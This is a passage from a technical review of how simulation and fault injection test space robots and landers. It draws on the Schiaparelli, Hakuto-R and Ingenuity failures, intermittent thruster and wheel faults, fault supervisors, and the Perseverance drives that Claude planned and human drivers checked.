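The team had analysed what would happen if a navigation component failed completely and its measurements were lost, but not if it kept working and produced biased measurements. NASA's investigators recommended checking simulations as rigorously as the flight software they are used to validate.

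Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. ESA's inspector general, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, describes the sequence of events:

1. The parachute opened, and the lander swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure.
2. The gyroscope unit raised a warning flag. While the flag was on, the software assumed that the lander was turning at the highest measurable rate. Its attitude estimate ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.
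3. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this into a height, the software used the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become a height of about −3.9 km.
4. Because the calculated height was below ground, the software released the parachute and ran the braking thrusters for only three seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at roughly 150 m/s.

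Before the flight, engineers ran Monte Carlo simulations that modelled the atmosphere, parachute, gyroscopes, radar and thrusters. The parachute model left out sideways movement and rapid changes in the canopy's area as it filled. The hardware test bench couldn't feed simulated motion into the gyroscope unit, so no closed-loop test included the real unit.

Engineers also believed the warning flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but never measured it. At 150 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would add an error of only about 2 degrees, while an error of 165 degrees takes 1.1 seconds to accumulate. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

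Engineers had some warning from the random runs, at least one of which produced a rotation above 150 degrees per second, but they didn't look for worse combinations around that case. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran its own Monte Carlo campaign with a more detailed parachute model, and the rotation exceeded the gyroscopes' limit in many runs, so random runs could have revealed the danger if the original parachute model had been better. Tolker-Nielsen recommends adding worst-case analysis to Monte Carlo campaigns because their results depend so heavily on the models.

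The first Hakuto-R lander, built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon in April 2023. According to ispace (2023), the lander flew over a crater rim about 3 km high, and its measured altitude rose sharply. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored all later readings. When the software calculated an altitude of zero, the lander was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell.

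The company had run many landing simulations, but they didn't adequately include the terrain along the final route. The company had changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021. SpaceNews reports that the original site was a plain with few craters. The newsletter Moon Monday adds that the simulations used real terrain data, but the extensive tests were for the earlier site.

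The filter was meant to protect the lander from a broken altimeter. The lander would probably have passed a test with a broken altimeter, because ignoring the readings would have been correct. Schiaparelli's designers had also planned for a faulty radar but not for a wrong attitude estimate. Whenever software compares an estimate with a measurement, engineers can simulate a disagreement twice, once with a wrong measurement and once with a wrong estimate. The second simulation might have exposed the problem in both landers.

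### When the planner and the simulator share a map

A planner can also misjudge the terrain before a robot moves. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 m and 246 m on Mars along routes planned with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples. It then chose waypoints, where the rover starts a new set of instructions.

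Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands to Mars. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the rover's human drivers also checked the plans using images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen. These images showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there. Otherwise, the plans needed only minor changes.

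The digital twin and the ground images test different things. A simulator can show that a command is incompatible with the rover's software, or that a route is too steep according to the map. But if it uses the same map as the planner, it can't reveal a hazard missing from the map. Neither JPL nor Anthropic states which terrain data the twin used. The large number of variables wouldn't solve this problem, because a patch of sand missing from the map would make many of them wrong together.

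Suppose 1 in 100 routes crosses soft sand that orbital images don't show, and the sand always traps the rover. The planner and the simulator both treat the ground as firm, so every simulated drive succeeds. After 2,995 simulated drives, the formula for campaigns with no failures would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but the real rate is at least 1 in 100.

Engineers can avoid this by giving the simulator a different map from the planner's, for example one with extra rocks and soft patches. They could decide how many to add by comparing orbital maps with ground images of places the rover has already visited. The simulated drives would then test whether the rover's own navigation system, which steers around obstacles between waypoints, can cope with errors in the map.

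For a servicing robot, the shared map is often the shape model of the client satellite. Church and Nikolian's method requires the positions of the eleven points on the satellite. If insulation has come loose after fifteen years in orbit, a renderer and a planner that use the original design will both omit this change. Engineers can bend or remove parts of the simulated satellite while leaving the planner's model unchanged. When the real robot arrives, it can photograph the satellite from a safe distance so that engineers can correct both models before the robot moves closer.

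## Can simulation test intermittent faults in supervised subsystems?

A loose connector can cut power to a camera whenever the robot vibrates and restore it a second later. This is an intermittent fault, one that comes and goes without repair. It is hard for a supervisor to catch because each check may happen while the camera is working.

Engineers distinguish three kinds of fault by how long they last:

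- **Permanent:** the part stays broken until someone repairs it, like a valve that has frozen shut.
- **Transient:** the fault happens once and leaves no damage. For example, radiation may flip one bit in a computer's memory.
- **Intermittent:** the fault keeps returning, usually because the part has a lasting defect that shows only under some conditions, such as heat, vibration or low speed.

To test a plan against any of these, engineers use fault injection. They deliberately make a part misbehave during a run and record how the plan and its supervisor respond. They can change an actuator's output, falsify a sensor reading, delay a message or flip a bit in a real flight processor. For a thruster, the injected fault can take the form

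u_act = (1 − s) u + s g(u)

where u is the commanded thrust, u_act is the thrust the robot receives, and g is one of SmallSatSim's fault functions, such as "stuck on". The switch s is 0 while the thruster works and 1 while it is faulty. If s stays at 1, the fault is permanent. An intermittent fault needs a schedule that turns s on and off.

*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* describes controllers tested with weakened actuators or a constant error added to their output. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) adds start and end times for the faults. In its simulation of a satellite with four reaction wheels, one wheel runs at 25 percent of its strength from 20 to 50 seconds, and another runs at 50 percent from 10 to 35 seconds. The program that estimates these faults therefore has to detect two recoveries as well as two failures.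 But each fault occurs only once, so the test doesn't show what happens when a wheel that seemed to have recovered fails again.

### Why a permanent fault isn't always the harder test

An intermittent fault can be worse than a permanent one, so engineers who test only permanent faults might miss the worst case. This can happen with the spring-damper controller described earlier. Suppose a leaking thruster pushes the 100 kg robot with 0.1 N. A permanent leak acts like the steady push in that example, which moved the robot at most 15.3 cm.

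Now suppose the thruster leaks for 32 seconds, stops for 32 seconds, and repeats this pattern. Each new burst begins just as the robot starts to swing in the direction of the push. The robot reaches 15.3 cm in the first burst, 19.5 cm in the second and 20.7 cm in the third. If it has to stay within 20 cm, it passes with a permanent leak but fails with an intermittent one, even though the intermittent leak is active for only 96 of the 160 seconds.

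### Counting the possible bursts

Testing every schedule would avoid guessing which one is worst. Suppose a robot with 12 thrusters performs a 600-second manoeuvre, and one thruster has a single burst of faulty behaviour that starts and ends on a whole second. A one-second burst can occur at 600 different times, a two-second burst at 599, and so on. Each thruster therefore has 600 × 601 / 2 = 180,300 possible bursts, for a total of 2,163,600 across all 12.

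Whether this is feasible depends on the simulator's speed. The detailed simulator in the Mars rendezvous study took about 40 minutes per run. Schwartz and colleagues tested a much faster one, SmallSatSim, with its simplest equations of motion. Simulating 4,096 robots in parallel on one graphics processor, it completed 10.9 million steps per second, each covering 0.05 seconds of flight. A 600-second manoeuvre takes 12,000 such steps, so this rate averages about 900 manoeuvres per second.

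| Faults to test | Runs | Time at 40 minutes per run | Time at SmallSatSim's benchmark speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One burst | 2.2 million | 165 years | 40 minutes |
| Two separate bursts on the same thruster | 65 billion | 4.9 million years | 2.3 years |
| Two bursts on any thrusters | 2.2 trillion | 168 million years | 77 years |

The 40-minute estimate is optimistic because the benchmark leaves out contact and the calculation leaves out the controller. If the controller needs 1 millisecond for each command and gives ten commands a second, it adds 6 seconds to every run, or about 150 days for all the one-burst cases on a single processor. Even without this added time, a complete test of two-burst cases is impractical, and an intermittent fault can easily have more than two bursts.

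Engineers can instead draw schedules at random. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 runs without a failure, which would take one computer 83 days at 40 minutes per run.

Independent draws almost never produce repeated bursts, just as they almost never keep a thruster stuck on. If a thruster has a 1 in a million chance of starting a burst in any second, the chance of two bursts in a 600-second manoeuvre is about 1 in 5.6 million.

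A thruster valve is unlikely to start sticking, but once it has, it will probably stick again. The simulator can represent this with three states: healthy, defective but working, and defective and failing. A healthy thruster rarely becomes defective. Once it does, it might have a 5 percent chance per second of starting to fail while it is working, and a 10 percent chance per second of recovering while it is failing. Failures would then last about 10 seconds on average, with about 20 seconds between them. To test how the plan copes with a defective valve, an engineer can start every run in the second state, then multiply the resulting failure rate by the chance of the defect to account for its rarity.

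### How a supervisor can miss a fault

Supervisors usually wait before they react, because a single odd reading may be noise. Suppose an alarm trips when a thruster has fired without a command for one continuous second. If the thruster sticks on permanently at 1 N, the supervisor closes a backup valve when the alarm trips. By then, the 100 kg robot is moving at 1 cm/s, and without correction it drifts about 60 cm in the first minute.

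A thruster that fires for 0.8 seconds out of every two never trips this alarm, because the timer resets to zero after each burst. The average force is 0.4 N, which moves an uncorrected robot 7.2 m in a minute. The alarm would have worked in a test with a permanently stuck thruster.

A better alarm lets the timer run down slowly instead of resetting it. If the timer falls a quarter as fast as it rises, it reaches one second during the second burst. But a thruster that fires for 0.8 seconds in every five still goes undetected, and moves the robot 2.9 m in a minute. Slowing the timer's fall further would catch this pattern too, but noise would cause more false alarms.

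The alarm doesn't depend on how the robot moves, so engineers can find these gaps without a full simulator. They can run thousands of on-off patterns through the alarm's software in a fraction of the time, then simulate only the patterns that don't trigger the alarm to see whether the controller can correct the resulting motion.

Recovery needs the same kind of test. Suppose a supervisor takes 10 seconds to restart a frozen camera, which then works for 5 seconds before freezing again. The supervisor is supposed to abort the approach after three failed restarts in a row, but it counts a restart as successful if the camera works for 3 seconds. It never records a failure, so it keeps restarting the camera indefinitely. During each restart, a robot approaching at 5 cm/s travels 50 cm without images. If engineers inject only one freeze, they see a single 10-second gap followed by a successful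 recovery.

### Reaction wheels that stopped responding

Flight experience shows which intermittent faults simulations leave out. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that used three reaction wheels to turn InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite built by two German universities. The network had trained only in simulation, where the satellite's inertia, sensor errors and magnetic disturbances varied but the wheels always responded to commands.

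After the software switched them on, each of the real wheels took a random time, up to about 20 seconds, to start responding to commands. In one manoeuvre, the wheels for the three axes started one after another. Near zero speed, a wheel could also stop responding in the middle of a manoeuvre. On 8 December 2025, one wheel twice in a row did not respond to commands for several seconds and then suddenly changed speed.

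The network still brought the satellite to its target attitude in all 13 manoeuvres of the two main sets of tests, and held it within 1 degree of the target on every axis for at least 15 seconds. The satellite's own gyroscopes provided these measurements, so the 1-degree figure doesn't include errors from gyroscope drift.

The simulation predicted the final accuracy well but not the settling time. Over seven manoeuvres, the satellite took an average of 66 seconds to settle in orbit, compared with 34 seconds in simulation. The extra half-minute was harmless for a satellite alone in its orbit, but a client turning at 0.08 rad/s beside a robot would turn about 92 degrees during a 20-second delay.

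Djebko and colleagues chose not to add the wheel problems to the simulator after the first flights, because they wanted to test whether the network could handle conditions it had never encountered. The network received its own last command and two successive readings of each wheel's speed, which was enough information to detect that a wheel wasn't responding. It is unclear whether it used this information. The satellite's standard controller met the 1-degree limit in only 5 of 13 manoeuvres, but its designers had tuned it by hand for much looser requirements, so this result is weak evidence about which type of controller handles such faults better.

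The faults also depended on wheel speed, with the wheels becoming unreliable below about 350 revolutions per minute. The team had learned before launch that speeds in this range were hard to measure and control, so the original network used magnetic coils to keep the wheels spinning faster. This took more than half an hour, but the operators limited experiments to 15 minutes, so the team flew only the part of the network that controlled the wheels. Its commands could then bring a wheel into the unreliable range. A simulator that switches faults on at random times would miss this connection, but engineers can reproduce it by making the fault depend on the wheel's simulated speed.

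InnoCube also had a supervisor, called the Safety Cage, which would switch off the controller if the satellite turned or its wheels spun too fast. It never intervened, so the flights didn't test whether it would have stopped a dangerous manoeuvre. They did show how a false reading could trigger it. In one test, the measured speed of a wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute although the satellite's motion didn't change. At a true speed of 350, the same jump would give a reading of 535. That is below this wheel's final limit of 700, but under the original limit of 500 it could have made the supervisor stop a healthy manoeuvre.

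Flight data can help engineers choose realistic schedules, but only if the readings are frequent enough. InnoCube's published data contain one reading every two seconds. At that rate, the thruster that fires for 0.8 seconds in every two would appear always on or always off, because each reading would fall at the same point in the cycle.

### One lost image on Mars

A brief fault can also have lasting effects. On 22 May 2021, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity made its sixth flight. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that the helicopter estimated its motion from accelerations and turning rates, then corrected the estimate with 30 camera images a second. The software used each image's timestamp to predict where rocks and ripples should appear in it, and treated any difference between the predicted and observed positions as an error in its motion estimate.

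About 54 seconds into the flight, Ingenuity's software lost one image, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp. If each timestamp was off by one image, or a thirtieth of a second, the helicopter would have moved about 13 cm in that time at 4 m/s. The software kept correcting errors that didn't exist. The helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, but landed within about 5 m of its target.

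The original fault was transient, but it affected the data for the rest of the flight. A supervisor that only counted missing images would have recorded one missing image, which is usually harmless. A simulator that removes one image and labels the others correctly would not have revealed the danger either. To reproduce this failure, engineers have to run the real software that receives and labels the images, and inject the fault before the images reach it.

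Engineers had designed the controller to tolerate large errors, including timing errors, and NASA credits the safe landing partly to this stability margin. The software also stopped using camera images in the last part of the descent, which ended the swinging before touchdown. Neither measure required predicting this fault. Ignoring the camera at the end would be harder for a robot gripping a satellite, because that is when it depends on the camera most.

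### A supervisor that wouldn't let go

After a fault, a controller may need time to regain control, and a supervisor that steps in too early can prevent that recovery. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) tested this conflict in Basilisk with a system called AMPLE-GNC. A small language model turns an operator's instructions into a formal plan, a second program checks the plan, and a controller carries it out. A supervisor with nine safety rules monitors all three.

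The controller uses the spacecraft's motion to estimate what is wrong with its actuators, then adjusts its commands. It recovered from 97.8 percent of faults in which an actuator pushed in the wrong direction and 94.4 percent of those in which it pushed with the wrong strength. A standard controller that didn't account for faults never recovered. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55 percent of the wrong-strength faults.

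These results apply to faults within the range used in training. Outside that range, a retrained version recovered from only 57 to 67 percent of faults. Training on four times as much data from the original range made the results worse, while training on a wider range of faults helped.

The first version of the supervisor was latching, so once it switched the spacecraft to a safe hold, the spacecraft stayed there. Shojaei found that this could suppress a controller that would have recovered. The improved supervisor intervenes only if the controller doesn't recover by a deadline. With this change, the controller remained in charge 94.5 percent of the time, and the supervisor still caught cases in which the controller didn't recover.

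The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a separate set of test runs. In the basic version, engineers might record 99 recovery times, sort them from shortest to longest and set the deadline at the 95th. A new recovery then has at least a 95 percent chance of meeting the deadline, provided it occurs under the same kind of conditions as the recorded ones.

An intermittent fault can break that condition. If the controller needs 12 seconds to adapt but the fault appears or disappears every 10, the controller is always adjusting to a state that has just ended. If the supervisor restarts the deadline with every new burst, it may never intervene. Shojaei's recovery rates group faults by type and severity, not by how often they return, so they don't show how the system would handle this case.

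### Planning for failures and adapting to them

Engineers can also reduce the need for quick recovery by choosing a path on which a failure does little harm. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) describes a planner that keeps an escape manoeuvre available throughout an approach. If some thrusters stick off, the remaining ones must still be able to move the spacecraft to a safe higher or lower orbit. This rule allows more paths than requiring passive safety would. The planner assumes that the failed thrusters stay off for the whole escape.

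*Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* goes further and chooses the path most likely to reach the goal despite failures. Its robot has eight thrusters and moves in a plane. The planner considers four modes: all thrusters work, the sideways ones have failed, the forward and backward ones have failed, or none work. It stores the probability of each mode in a list p and updates the list at every waypoint:

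p_new = R P p

P contains the probabilities of moving from one mode to another. R removes the modes in which the robot couldn't reach the next waypoint. The sum of the remaining probabilities is the chance that the mission is still on course. If each step has a 1 percent chance of failure and every failure would make the next waypoint unreachable, the sum falls from 1 to 0.99 in the first step.

In the test case, an obstacle stood between the robot and its goal. The planner first moved the robot out from behind the obstacle, then aimed it straight at the goal, so that it would drift there even without thrusters. The chance of success fell to 0.951 during the first part and then stayed constant, compared with 0.878 for an earlier version of the path. A servicing robot that drifted into its goal could hit the client satellite. Engineers would therefore have to choose a safer goal for when all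 thrusters fail.

*Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* also reports single runs on a real robot that floated on air bearings. The researchers injected the failures after the robot had cleared the obstacle, when, according to the plan, the robot could still succeed. Because the floor was uneven, they imitated a total loss of thrust by using a controller to keep the robot moving at constant speed. These runs show that the robot could follow the planned path, but they don't test the predicted 95.1 percent.

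The matrix P has no transitions from a failed mode to a working one. If a failed thruster sometimes recovers, the plan can remain valid as long as the software stops using it. But in the model, a failed thruster exerts no force, so the model doesn't cover one that fires without a command.

Some researchers let the controller learn the robot's new behaviour after a failure. Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, trained a neural network to predict how a simulated spacecraft with 12 thrusters would move. Then they disabled three thrusters on one side of its centre and gave the controller 60 minutes to adapt. The network updated its predictions from the spacecraft's motion, and a second network was trained on those predictions.

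The controller failed completely without adaptation. Adaptation quickly improved performance, but it became unstable and declined again later in the hour. Orsula and colleagues think the updates gradually overwrote what the network had learned before the failure. The calculations also need far more power than computers built for space can supply. The researchers repeated each test only three times, all in simulation, and the disabled thrusters stayed disabled throughout.

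A thruster that fails and then recovers could cause problems for any controller that adapts slowly. Suppose a thruster alternately works for ten seconds and fails for ten, and the controller estimates that it delivers half its normal thrust. The controller doubles its commands to compensate, so the robot receives either twice the intended thrust or none. The average thrust is correct, but the alternation can make the robot swing, as the intermittent leak can in the spring-and-damper example.

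### Testing the robot's own parts

Instead of waiting for a fault to reveal itself, a robot can carry out small test movements to find it. Ragan, Rivière, Hadaegh and colleagues (2024), in *Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance*, present a method for this called s-FEAST. Ragan (2025), in *Planning for an Uncertain Future*, explains it in detail:

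1. Engineers list the faults to consider, such as different combinations of dead thrusters and sensors. The software assigns a probability to each and keeps a separate estimate of the robot's position and speed for each.
2. The software simulates many possible sequences of test movements and the measurements that might follow. It prefers sequences that would leave one fault much more probable than the others.
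3. It penalizes sequences that carry too high a risk of collision.
4. The robot makes the first movement, measures the result, updates the probabilities and plans again.

In the second step, the software adds the squares of the probabilities. Two equally likely faults score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If a test changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the score rises to 0.82.

For the third, it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of extreme values without assuming a bell curve. If the predicted distance to an obstacle has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of a collision is at most about σ²/μ². With a mean of 1 m and a standard deviation of 20 cm, this upper limit is 4 percent. The true risk is often much lower, so the method may reject some safe movements.

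Ragan tested s-FEAST on a robot that floated on a flat floor and was heading for a model comet. Both thrusters that could have slowed it had failed. A version of the method designed only to gather information would have crashed the robot. With s-FEAST, the robot turned, identified the fault and moved away.

This success depends on an explicit assumption that the fault doesn't change with time. Suppose a working thruster produces a visible push in 95 percent of test firings, and measurement errors make a dead one appear to do so in 5 percent. If the thruster is equally likely to be working or dead at first, five visible pushes make it about 2.5 million times more likely to be working than dead. If it then stops working, five firings without a visible push only bring the odds back to even, because the old evidence still counts in full.

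If the software instead allows a 1 percent chance that the thruster's condition changes between tests, two firings without a push are enough to make "dead" the more likely explanation. But allowing for changes requires much more computation. With ten possible faults that never change, the software needs ten estimates of the robot's motion. If the fault can change at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible histories, so the software has to merge or discard most of them.

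The planning, adaptation and self-testing studies therefore all used permanent faults. The evidence on faults that come and go is mostly accidental:

| Work | Fault | Did it come and go? |
|---|---|---|
| Djebko and colleagues | Wheels that started late or stopped responding | Yes, in orbit, without anyone injecting it |
| NASA | One lost image, then wrong times | No, one event with a lasting effect |
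| *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* | Weakened wheels and false sensor signals | Each came and went once, in simulation |
| Shojaei | Actuators with the wrong direction or strength | Recovery rates not separated by duration |
| *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* | Thrusters stuck off | No |
| *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* | Loss of some or all thrusters | No |
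| Orsula and colleagues | Loss of three thrusters | No |
| Ragan | Failed thrusters and sensors | No |

Caltech's *new approach to autonomous vehicle safety* suggests that a spacecraft could also run s-FEAST before a risky manoeuvre, to check that everything works. A short check is useful for finding permanent faults but can easily miss intermittent ones. If a thruster malfunctions for one minute in every twenty, a ten-second check at a random moment misses the fault about 94 percent of the time. Engineers are more likely to catch the fault if they check the part under the conditions that bring it out, which on InnoCube would mean running the wheels close to zero speed.
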